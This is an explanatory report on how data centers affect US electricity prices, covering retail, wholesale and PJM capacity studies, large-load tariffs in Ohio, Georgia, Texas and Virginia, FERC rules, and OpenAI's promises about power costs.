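By 2025, data centers had raised the typical American household's bill only slightly, according to most studies of retail prices, and in some states they may have lowered it. Wholesale prices have risen more, especially in PJM, the regional market that includes Ohio. PJM's auctions have set high capacity prices through May 2029, so households there will pay much of the cost after the years these studies cover.

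### Studies of retail prices

The newest study, by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, covers 42 utilities and 385 data centers. They estimated what prices at those utilities would have been without the data centers that opened or expanded between 2020 and 2025. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that these openings and expansions raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, so a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month pays $1.70 more a month. The effect is about 4 percent of the total increase over the period, which implies that residential prices rose by roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly all of it for other reasons.

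Industrial prices rose by $5.40 per megawatt-hour because of data centers, three times as much. Factories may therefore need protection more than homes do.

The researchers found no discernible increase from the data centers of large technology companies. The increases came with colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses. That could mean the technology companies pay more of their own costs, or that they choose utilities with more room to grow. (Netessine held a part-time research role at Amazon until April 2026, and Harvard says the authors received no research funding from the companies discussed.)

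In the MIT working paper *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) found that the arrival of data centers raises residential rates by 2.1 percent, a somewhat larger effect over a longer period, 2010 to 2024. The average residential price in July 2026 was 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026). At that price, a 2.1 percent increase adds nearly $4 a month to the same home's bill.

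The average increase in all retail rates was 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities, smaller at publicly owned ones, and zero at cooperatives. Investor-owned utilities profit from building more, and Meeks and colleagues found that the investment on which they may earn a return grew. But cooperatives also serve different places and customers, so the profit motive may not explain the whole gap. Prices rose less where utilities began using their equipment more fully, as one would expect if new customers were sharing its fixed cost.

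Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, a study for EPRI. They estimate that data centers lowered residential rates between 2015 and 2024. Developers look for cheap power, so a simple comparison of states could make data centers appear to keep prices low. To avoid this, they used the number of miles planned for each state in the 1947 interstate highway plan. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centers need fiber, so states with more planned miles attracted more data centers for a reason that should have little to do with today's electricity prices. They then compared states' rates within each region, allowing for differences in population and economic output.

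They estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity cuts residential rates by 3.5 percent, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. They calculate that data centers cut the average household's rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, but that calculation uses their estimate for the whole decade. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large and would give a cut of about 3 percent.

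The highway method also has a weakness, because states with more planned highway tend to be larger, and land area can affect grid costs in ways that population and economic output don't capture. When the researchers looked at year-to-year changes instead, they found no effect, which they take as a sign that the savings arrive slowly. The study is better evidence that data centers did not raise average rates much before 2025 than that they lowered them.

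Rutgers University researchers compared ZIP codes in New Jersey to look for local effects. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) called the evidence "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude". In October, one of the researchers wrote that the short answer to whether data centers were raising the state's bills was "mostly not yet" (Tuvel, 2026, *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?*).

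A comparison of ZIP codes can only show costs that differ between ZIP codes. If data centers in Virginia raise the capacity price across PJM, homes in Newark and in rural New Jersey both pay more, and the comparison doesn't show the increase. The national studies have a milder version of the same problem when they compare utilities or states in the same market.

Averages also hide differences over time and between households. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) compared counties and found that electricity prices rise, but only some time after data centers arrive. A study that CBS News reported in *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* found that lower-income rural households bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

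### Wholesale prices

Economists can estimate data centers' effect on a whole market by modeling it with and without them. Kay, Reaser and Taylor did this at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *Processing Power* (2026). In their model, the cheapest available power plants meet demand each hour across 23 regional markets, which trade electricity over lines of limited capacity. The model shows that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally and 15 percent in northern Virginia by 2025. The researchers expect the national effect to reach 12.3 percent by 2028.

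About half of the extra money went to plants that would have run anyway and now earn a higher price. Electricity trade also spread the price increase to regions with few data centers, so a community that rejects every data center can still pay part of the increase.

The size of the effect is less certain than the precise estimates imply. The paper's first version estimated the national increase at 3 to 5 percent and said prices could rise by 50 percent by 2028 if developers built every data center they proposed and used them heavily. The revised version's main forecast for 2028 is a quarter of that 50 percent increase.

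A University of Southern California study found a much more local effect in California. Where a data center connected, the cost of congestion on nearby lines rose by $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour, while the system-wide price of energy did not change measurably. This summary of the study comes from *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, in which the National Center for Energy Analytics defends data centers, but a large customer on a crowded line would be expected to have a local effect.

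Texas may see larger increases. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* simulates 371 projects announced there, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. They would raise household electricity prices by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. If developers can build gas plants near the data centers, the increase falls to 0.92 cents. Many announced data centers never open, so both estimates are probably too high.

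### The PJM market monitor's estimate

The largest estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. In its July 2026 auction, PJM bought capacity for the year beginning in June 2028. The monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total cost, or 38 percent, to data centers, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. For the last four main auctions together, the monitor attributed $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent, to data centers.

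PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next. The three auctions since then cleared at $329.17, $333.44 and $325.00, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Temporary price caps kept those three prices from going higher.

At $325 per megawatt-day, a home that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak accounts for about $356 a year in capacity costs. If data centers are responsible for 38 percent of that, their share is $135 a year, or about $11 a month. That is more than six times the $1.70 in the Harvard and Pennsylvania study, whose data end in 2025, only months after the first of the high prices took effect.

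The monitor gets its figures by recalculating each auction. It keeps the offers that power plant owners made, takes data centers out of PJM's demand forecast, and works out what the auction would then have cost. It attributes the difference from the actual cost to data centers.

One objection to the calculation is that it assumes the same supply of power plants with or without data centers. If data centers had never come to PJM, prices would have stayed lower for longer, and owners would probably have closed more old plants and built fewer new ones, which would have reduced the saving. The monitor partly accepts this, saying in a passage that RTO Insider quotes that supply might have become tight eventually, but slowly enough to give the market time to react. Its assumption is reasonable for a single auction, since nobody can build a large power plant in a few months, but less convincing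 for four auctions in a row.

The same calculation can also attribute higher costs to other causes, such as power plant retirements. Suppose an auction would cost a third less without 10,000 megawatts of data center demand. It would also cost about a third less if 10,000 megawatts of retired plants were still running. An analyst could correctly attribute the same third of the cost to either data centers or the retirements.

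PJM and at least one state regulator blame several causes. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* cites the surge in data center demand and supply-chain problems. A September 2026 report for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission cites growing demand, plant retirements and the slow arrival of new plants. Still, data center demand changed more suddenly than the other causes.

The monitor's totals also overstate what other customers pay. PJM (2026) points out that the $16.4 billion is not the cost to customers, because utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price. The total also includes what data centers pay for their own capacity. Capacity is only one part of the cost of wholesale power. According to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026), wholesale power in PJM cost $56.7 billion in the part of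 2026 that the monitor had covered by late August, up 46 percent from a year earlier, and data center load made up 9 percent of that cost.

### Paying for data centers that do not exist yet

Much of the capacity cost comes from forecasts. PJM buys capacity in advance, normally three years ahead but less in recent auctions, so it has to estimate how many data centers will be running. The monitor found that $6.2 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction came from data centers that had not yet been built (Energy Central, *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*). Those forecasts raised the price by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centers raised it by 4 percent, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026).

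The monitor attributed $21.3 billion, or 45 percent, of the cost of capacity in the three auctions to data center forecasts. The association said in its headline that forecasts of unbuilt data centers cost customers $47 billion over three years, but that is roughly the total cost of capacity in those auctions.

There is good reason to doubt the forecasts, because developers often ask several utilities for power while planning to build only once, and each utility may include the project in its own forecast. PJM had planned to buy an extra 6,800 megawatts to make up for the shortfall in its July auction. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Part of July's high price may therefore reflect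 demand that utilities no longer expect.

In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports their warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. Removing data centers entirely is also risky, because some will open and PJM would have to get their power from somewhere else.

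### Why prices rose less in growing states

In 2025, the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the economic consultancy Brattle Group published what became the main evidence against the claim that data centers have raised other people's bills. They compared states from 2019 to 2024. Retail prices fell by more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest, and generally rose in states where demand shrank. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) updated the analysis and reached largely the same conclusions.

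Utilities' costs rose in those years mostly because of maintenance, a fixed cost that states with growing demand could spread over more sales. But the comparison covers all growth in demand, from factories and new homes as well as data centers. Companies also tend to expand where power is cheap, which would produce some of the same pattern even if growth had no effect on prices.

PJM was an exception to the pattern even then, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). The period also ended before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025.

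Growth lowers average prices only while new supply costs less than the current average. Watten and colleagues think this was true nearly everywhere in the years they studied. Since then, gas turbines have become scarce, with waits of up to seven years. Transformers are also in short supply, and tariffs have made solar panels more expensive. The researchers warn that such constraints could reverse their result.

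Electricity demand is also growing faster. It grew by 1.5 percent a year from 2021 to 2024, and utilities could often meet that growth with equipment they already had. Data centers used about 4.5 percent of the country's electricity in 2024. By 2030 they could use 11.8 percent and account for more than 40 percent of growth in demand, according to Berkeley Lab projections in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

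Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and they use over 20 percent of its electricity, but its residential rates rose at about the average pace from 2015 to 2024. The legislature's research commission, JLARC, concluded in December 2024 that data centers were paying the cost of serving them under existing rates. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill from Dominion, the state's largest utility, by 2040. Rates that charge everyone the system's average cost can be fair and still allow that increase.

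Carnegie Mellon University projects that electricity costs will rise by more than 25 percent in central and northern Virginia by 2030. AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills* attributes the projected increase to old, expensive coal plants, which stay open in the university's model to meet the new demand. The figure is a forecast that depends on current policies staying in place, though some readers treat it as an increase that has already happened.

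### Costs that utilities pass on through rates

Some costs reach other customers through decisions that state commissions review, without any change in the market. Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative examined 40 regulatory proceedings and found that households were paying for infrastructure that utilities built for data centers, according to *Utility customers already subsidizing data center boom* (Tomich, 2025). In *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill*, Martin and Peskoe argue that utilities also offer data centers special rates and shift the cost of the discounts to the public. Their cases show how costs are shifted but not how much this adds to a typical bill.

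The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, found that utilities in seven PJM states, including Ohio, passed on about $4.3 billion in costs to customers in 2024 for transmission projects that connect data centers. Customers will repay that money over decades, so the effect on any one year's bill is much smaller. Because these lines serve particular customers, a commission could charge those customers for them without modeling an entire market.

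### Other reasons for rising bills

Residential bills would have risen without data centers. From 2021 to 2024, electricity rates rose by 5.2 percent a year, slightly less than core consumer prices, according to Watten and colleagues. The increases were concentrated in the Northeast and on the West Coast. California's average price rose by nearly 40 percent, largely because of wildfires, and the state added relatively few data centers.

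In other places, utilities are replacing old lines and poles or repairing hurricane damage. Fuel prices also affect bills because gas plants often set the wholesale price of electricity, and natural gas became much more expensive in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, found no single cause for the increases from 2019 to 2024.

The pattern changed in 2025, when electricity prices rose faster than inflation. *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review, attributes this to various regional causes, not just growing demand. Market manipulation is an unlikely explanation for higher energy prices in PJM, at least in the first nine months of 2026, the period covered by Monitoring Analytics' *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE* (2026).

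Data centers can also raise these other costs. They compete with utilities for transformers and turbines, which makes it more expensive to replace old equipment anywhere in the country. They also increase demand for natural gas. Watten and colleagues expected this to have little effect on gas prices because American prices follow world markets, but they note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has left US export terminals running at their limit. With no room to export more, extra demand at home raises domestic prices more.

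### How the estimates fit together

The studies disagree less than their headlines do, because they measure different prices in different years.

| Estimate | Place and period | Price | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine, in Nordqvist | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | Residential | Up 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* | Texas, projected to 2030 | Residential | Up 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour |
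| Meeks and colleagues | US utilities, 2010–2024 | Residential | Up 2.1 percent |
| Kay and colleagues | 23 US markets, by 2025 | Wholesale | Up 6.9 percent |
| PJM's market monitor, in Utility Dive | PJM, last four auctions | Capacity | 46 percent of the total cost |
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2015–2024 | Residential | Down 3.5 percent when data center capacity doubles |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group | US states, 2019–2024 | Retail, after inflation | Fell where total demand grew fastest |

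An increase in wholesale power prices can raise household bills by a smaller percentage, because generation is only part of the bill. If generation makes up half the bill, a 6.9 percent wholesale increase adds about 3.5 percent, before any savings from sharing the cost of the wires with data centers. Utilities' own power plants and long-term contracts further reduce or delay the effect.

Only the EPRI and MIT results are hard to reconcile. Both studies cover residential rates nationwide over much the same years, yet EPRI found a decrease and MIT found an increase. The MIT study compared utilities before and after data centers arrived, while the EPRI study compared states. A state could have lower rates overall even if the utilities that serve data centers raised theirs. Or one of the methods may be wrong. In either case, the average effect before 2025 was a few percent at most, too small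 to explain most of the increase people saw on their bills.

### Georgia and Ohio

Georgia has no capacity auction, so the studies of regulated utilities are a better guide there than the PJM figures. But the favorable results from 2019 to 2024 are weak evidence of how OpenAI's campus will affect other customers' bills, because the campus is too large for Georgia Power to serve with spare equipment. The effect will depend mostly on who pays for the new power plants.

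Residents won't be able to tell from their bills alone whether the campus has raised their rates. Georgia Power's rates had already risen to pay for two new reactors at Plant Vogtle, which cost more than $30 billion. Fuel prices and storms will continue to affect bills after the campus opens. Checking OpenAI's promise that rates "will not go up" because of the project requires estimating what they would have been without it, much as the PJM monitor does. OpenAI's auditor will have to choose a method for that estimate, and the choice could determine whether the auditor finds that OpenAI kept its promise.

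In Ohio, the market price is the larger concern. The computers planned for Pike County would need power equal to nearly 6 percent of the capacity PJM bought in July, which is more than that auction's 6.8-gigawatt shortfall. If none of the campus's new power plants is ready when the first 800 megawatts of computers open in 2028, the campus will add demand to a market that is already short of capacity.

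PJM's price cap limits how much other customers would pay for this, but it covers only four auctions, and July's was the third. Unless regulators extend the cap, the years it covers would end before most of the Pike County campus opens. Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, says that under PJM's current rules, technology companies cannot keep their White House promise to protect consumers, however willing they are to pay. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, or to buy capacity in a separate auction where their demand would not raise the price for everyone else.

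## Which rules already make large power users pay?

Ohio and Georgia, where OpenAI plans its two largest campuses, both adopted special terms for big electricity users in 2025, months before OpenAI made its first promise about power costs. These terms already require much of what OpenAI promises in the compact. They mainly protect other customers when a utility builds for a data center that then uses too little power or leaves early, and they do not address the high capacity prices in PJM.

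### How a large-load tariff works

A tariff is a utility's approved list of rates and conditions. Under an ordinary tariff, customers can use as little power as they like and close their accounts at any time. This works for households because when one family moves out, another usually moves in. But a utility may not be able to replace a customer that uses as much power as a city, so a large-load tariff adds conditions for customers whose demand exceeds a certain level.

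The size threshold determines who has to accept those conditions. It is 25 megawatts at AEP Ohio, a utility with 1.5 million customers, and 100 megawatts at Georgia Power. Georgia adds up a customer's demand across adjoining pieces of land, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting a campus into several accounts.

A minimum contract length requires the customer to keep paying for some years after the utility has built infrastructure to serve it. The contract often starts with a "load ramp", a period when the data center opens in stages and its demand grows to the agreed level.

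The minimum monthly payment deals with demand forecasts that turn out too high. Suppose a utility needs to collect $60 million a year, or $60,000 per megawatt, to cover its spending on equipment for a 1,000-megawatt data center. The data center draws only 400 megawatts.

| Minimum payment | Data center pays | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24 million | $36 million |
| 65 percent of contracted demand | $39 million | $21 million |
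| 85 percent of contracted demand | $51 million | $9 million |

Many tariffs also require the customer to pay for its own connection while the utility is building it. That money never enters the rate base, so other customers can't be charged for it. If a customer leaves before its contract ends, an exit fee secured by collateral covers some of what remains unpaid.

These terms matter most when a data center uses less power than it ordered. A data center that uses all of it pays the utility's normal rate. If that rate reflects average cost, other customers can still pay more because of new power plants, even when the tariff has a strict minimum payment.

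### AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio in 2023. Developers there, most of them planning data centers, had asked for more than 30,000 megawatts. In May 2024, the utility proposed a special tariff, and two groups then negotiated rival versions of it. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a manufacturers' group were among the supporters of one version (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio, the staff of the state's utility commission, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart supported the other, which the commission adopted on July 9, 2025.

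The technology companies wanted the same terms for every customer of 50 megawatts or more, with lower minimum payments and an easier exit, according to News From The States. Their argument for equal terms was reasonable, because a steel mill that closes early leaves a utility with the same power lines not yet paid for as a data center of the same size. But the commission, in a passage that EPRI quotes, found that data centers "pose a different type of risk" because the whole industry could run into trouble at once.

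Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta all opposed the tariff that Ohio adopted. *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers, argues that the companies' version would have shifted more costs onto households. By March 2026, all four companies had signed the White House pledge to pay for power whether or not they use it.

Under the tariff, a large new data center pays for at least 85 percent of the capacity it contracts for, even if it uses less. The previous minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys. Smaller data centers get more flexible terms. The minimum applies to demand charges, although some descriptions, including AEP Ohio's own, refer to 85 percent of the "energy" a customer subscribes to. An idle data center therefore still pays most of its share of the cost of the wires but doesn't have to buy electricity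 it doesn't use.

The load ramp can last up to four years, and the contract must run for at least eight years after it, hence the commonly reported figure of 12 years. A data center must also post more collateral unless it has strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. WYSU (2025) reports that owners must prove they are financially viable and must pay an exit fee if they cancel a project or can't meet their obligations. The tariff also applies to existing data centers that expand by more than 25 megawatts.

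Manufacturers objected to the tariff. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) reports that the association's expert witness testified that the tariff could create "several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The association also pointed out that AEP had told investors the contractual minimums were helping to raise its revenue. Raising more revenue from data centers is partly the purpose of the tariff, so the increase alone isn't evidence of harm. But there is a real danger that a utility with guaranteed payments will build too readily, since it earns a return on what it builds and the guarantee ends long before the equipment wears out.

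In the autumn of 2025, AEP Ohio reported that data centers' requests for power had fallen from more than 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000 after the tariff took effect. Many of the missing requests were probably speculative or duplicates, though some may have been real projects that moved to a utility with easier terms. Either way, AEP Ohio had less reason to build lines for data centers that would never open, and the drop should also make PJM's demand forecasts more accurate.

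The terms have not kept the largest developers away. AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose 22 percent to 84 gigawatts, mostly because of a 10.4-gigawatt data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*).

In April 2026, the commission approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers on top of the 2025 tariff, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). In the summer, it ordered data centers to notify AEP Ohio before increasing their electricity use. The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026) reports that regulators meant this order to protect other large customers from higher rates.

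### Does the tariff apply in Pike County?

The tariff appears to cover the Pike County campus. AEP Ohio (2026) says it will build the transmission lines for the site, and AEP counts SB Energy's Ohio data center among its contracted loads. The campus, at about 10 gigawatts, is about 400 times the tariff's minimum size. SB Energy owns the campus, so it, rather than OpenAI, would presumably sign the utility contract and owe the minimum payments, the collateral and any exit fee.

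The final terms could still differ from the tariff because Ohio law allows a utility and a large customer to agree on a special arrangement if the commission approves it. When AEP Ohio and SB Energy announced the project in March, they left the details of cost recovery to later regulatory filings but said SB Energy would pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission, equal to about $2,800 per AEP Ohio customer. AEP Ohio said this would "help avoid" higher transmission rates, which is more cautious than OpenAI's promise in August that no costs would shift to other ratepayers.

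PJM plans to study the project under its state agreement approach (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). PJM created this process for transmission that a state wants for its own policy reasons. The sponsoring state normally takes responsibility for the cost, which protects customers elsewhere in PJM. Ohio's customers would then depend on SB Energy to pay the $4.2 billion as promised.

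The project also includes about 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power plants. If they open on time, they will produce roughly as much power as the data center uses, which would greatly reduce the data center's effect on PJM's capacity price. But the tariff does not require the plants to be built. AEP Ohio mainly owns wires, and the minimum payment covers the cost of delivering power, not generating it.

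### Georgia's rule

On January 23, 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission unanimously approved a rule allowing new customers above 100 megawatts to be billed on terms beyond the standard ones (*PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers*, 2025). The rule let Georgia Power add such terms to its contracts but did not change the rates data centers pay, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

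The commission requires Georgia Power to use that latitude in a way "designed to protect existing customers" from any of the costs of adding large new ones. Data centers also pay for transmission and distribution as construction proceeds, according to Capitol Beat News Service (2025).

In April 2025, the Georgia Public Service Commission approved a framework for Georgia Power's contracts with large customers. Under the commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations*, a large customer pays the normal rate or a minimum bill in each billing period, whichever is higher. The minimum is supposed to recover the cost of the transmission and power plants the customer requires. A customer that leaves early owes the minimum bill for every remaining period of its contract.

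| Term | AEP Ohio | Georgia Power |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Data centers above 25 megawatts | Any new customer of 100 megawatts or more |
| Contract length | At least 8 years after a ramp of up to 4 | Set in each contract; typically about 15 years |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85 percent of contracted capacity | Set in each contract |
| What the minimum pays for | Delivery | Transmission and power plants |
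| Collateral | Depends on credit ratings and cash | Set in each contract |
| Leaving early | Exit fee | Minimum bills for the rest of the contract |

Georgia's framework covers more of the cost, but outsiders can check Ohio's more easily. Anyone can look up Ohio's 85 percent figure, while Georgia Power calculates each minimum bill itself. The commission's staff found Georgia Power's method reasonable in concept but had no calculation they could reproduce. They concluded they could not tell whether the minimum bills would be adequate until they saw the amounts in actual contracts.

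### Can Georgia Power pass OpenAI's costs to other customers?

The commission wants to keep the costs of Project Camellia from being passed on to existing ratepayers, but the April order does not guarantee this. OpenAI says that under the commission's rules, those costs "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers", and the American Public Power Association describes the rules in much the same way.

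The order sets goals that Georgia Power's contracts must aim to meet. It does not commit the commission to blocking the utility from recovering a shortfall from other customers if a contract misses those goals. If the minimum bills turn out too low, a future commission would decide whether Georgia Power's shareholders or its customers pay the difference.

The review of each contract is also limited, because a contract worth billions of dollars could pass without a vote. Georgia Power files the contract at least 30 days before signing it, along with evidence that it complies. If the staff do not object within those 30 days, the contract counts as approved. If they do object, it still counts as approved unless the commissioners act within another 30 days.

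Cost overruns are another possible gap. The commission can later raise the normal rates a large customer pays, but it cannot change the minimum bill in a signed contract in the same way. Suppose Georgia Power sets OpenAI's minimum bill assuming a gas plant will cost $2 billion, and the plant ends up costing $3 billion. The minimum bill would still reflect the lower figure. If OpenAI was still drawing enough power, it would pay part of the overrun through higher normal rates, but so would other customers if the commission spread the cost among them. If OpenAI left early, it would owe only the original minimum.

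The contract could also end before OpenAI has paid off the power plants. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's minimum bill is high enough to pay them off in time.

Georgia Power has promised not to collect any shortfall from other ratepayers if OpenAI ends its contract early, which narrows some of these gaps. The promise goes beyond the April order, but it does not clearly cover a plant that costs too much or a contract that ends on schedule. OpenAI could accurately say that Georgia requires its contract to protect existing customers, but "cannot" is too strong.

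### The argument over Georgia Power's expansion

Herrera reports in *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion* that the commission unanimously approved nearly 9,885 megawatts of new generation for Georgia Power. Herrera attributes the forecast growth in demand largely to data centers. OpenAI's campus alone would need power equal to about a third of the approved amount.

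Consumer advocates were already complaining before the 2025 rule that data centers were driving up rates. By January 2025, a series of increases since late 2022 had added about $43 to the average Georgia Power bill, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Much of that came from the Vogtle reactors and fuel, so the total does not show how much data centers added to bills. The advocates' stronger argument is that households could be left paying for the new plants if data centers use less power than Georgia Power expects. Secrecy about the contracts makes that risk hard to judge.

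Georgia Power replies that large customers will pay for what they need and that their payments will put downward pressure on household bills. According to the Georgia Public Service Commission, the utility itself asked for the 100-megawatt rule, citing the need to protect customers "in the event large projects do not materialize". So the utility and its critics agree that the risk exists but disagree about whether the contracts cover it. Publishing the minimum bills, or at least the method used to calculate them, would do more to settle that disagreement than another forecast of savings.

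### Texas and Virginia

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025. It applies mainly to new customers of 75 megawatts or more and concentrates on the start of a project. A developer has to pay at least $100,000 for the first study of its request, show that it controls the site, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. Large customers must also contribute to the cost of connecting them. These terms discourage speculative requests, but they do not set a statewide minimum payment like Ohio's. (The law also allows for mandatory power cuts in emergencies.)

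The law also ordered a review of how Texas divides transmission costs, which may have a larger effect on bills. Shares have depended on demand during four peak intervals a year, so a data center can lower its share by cutting its use at those times. Lawmakers gave the state utility commission until the end of 2026 to change its rules. In its August letter to the governor, OpenAI said that AI infrastructure "should pay its own way", which would be hard to reconcile with using the grid all year while avoiding most of the transmission charge.

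Virginia's rule is closer to Ohio's. Dominion proposed a separate rate class for customers of 25 megawatts or more that use power steadily, with contracts of at least 14 years and an exit fee, according to EPRI. The state commission approved the class in November 2025, to begin in January 2027. These customers will pay transmission and distribution charges on at least 85 percent of their contracted demand, and generation charges on at least 60 percent. Dominion owns power plants even though it belongs to PJM, so Virginia's rule can cover part of the generation costs that AEP Ohio's tariff leaves out.

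### Federal rules on connecting large customers

States regulate retail sales and decide where power plants go, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. It is less clear who regulates a data center's direct connection to high-voltage lines. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for such connections, arguing that FERC has authority over them.

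FERC chose a narrower approach. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to justify their existing rules for large customers or propose new ones. The orders cover new customers of at least 50 megawatts that connect above 69 kilovolts (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). FERC also wants the operators to publish what grid upgrades cost and to create standard "Cost Recovery Agreements". Under these, whoever requests transmission for a large customer would commit a minimum amount toward the upgrades, so that others would not have to pay for them if the customer never arrived or used less power than expected.

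In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC found that the proposed cuts intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. The decision left PJM without its main proposal for dealing with data centers that open before their power plants do.

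Grid operators replied to the June orders on November 16. According to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026), PJM proposed a single one-year review for requests from both large customers and new power plants. This should make it easier to match a data center with new supply, but it would not by itself make the data center pay for that supply. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and openness about costs. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes five separate sets of reforms, so the terms will vary by region even if FERC accepts them all.

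None of this will affect Project Camellia, because Georgia Power does not belong to any of the six regions. Most of Texas is also outside them.

### How far OpenAI's promise goes beyond the rules

In Georgia, the promise to pay the full cost of power adds little to what the state already expects. Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI must include a minimum bill meant to cover the plants and lines OpenAI needs, along with collateral and a charge for leaving early. The compact's financial assurances would be an improvement only if they were larger than that collateral or came earlier. OpenAI's July promises add more. It promised that residents' rates will not rise because of the project and that a public audit will check this, while the state requires only a contract designed to prevent such an increase.

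The compact does not apply in Ohio, but SB Energy's promise to pay for the transmission lines there could cover much more than the tariff requires. If AEP Ohio charged the campus for the $4.2 billion of lines over 40 years, and the campus paid only the 85 percent minimum for 12 years, the campus would repay about $1.1 billion and leave $3.1 billion for others to pay. SB Energy has promised to pay the full $4.2 billion, but the value of that promise depends on the cost-recovery terms regulators approve.

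Neither Ohio's tariff nor OpenAI's promises in the state require anyone to compensate other customers for higher capacity prices. The compact's promise on power would matter more at a future campus in a state without a large-load tariff, where OpenAI's deposit might be the only one the utility receives.

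## Can a campus cut its power use when the grid is short?

An AI data center can probably cut its power use for a few hours at a time, though the best-known field test involved only 256 chips. Such cuts could let a utility avoid building plants that would sit idle most of the year. OpenAI's contract in Georgia lets the utility reduce deliveries to the campus by up to 1,000 megawatts, about 31 percent of the planned total. The companies have not announced how often the utility can do this or what OpenAI gets in return.

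### The cost of the busiest hours

A utility has to meet the highest demand of the year, which usually comes on a few very hot afternoons or very cold mornings. Suppose demand peaks at 16,000 megawatts but exceeds 15,000 in only 80 hours of the year. The utility still needs plants for the last 1,000 megawatts. If those plants cost $1 billion, customers pay about $100 million for them in the first year, at the rates used earlier. If the plants run at half power for those 80 hours, they produce 40,000 megawatt-hours. Each megawatt-hour then costs $2,500 before fuel, while one of ordinary energy might cost $60.

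A customer that cuts its power use by 1,000 megawatts during those 80 hours makes the plants unnecessary. Such a customer is a flexible load, and utilities call the service demand response.

Flexibility can also get a data center connected sooner. A grid often lacks room for a new campus only at the busiest times. If the campus agrees to cut its power use whenever existing lines are full, it could open before the utility finishes new ones. Lehane (2025) urged the White House science office to support this approach, which Texas calls "Connect and Manage". A technology executive told Canary Media that the wait for power in Loudoun County, Virginia, has grown from three or four years to six or seven.

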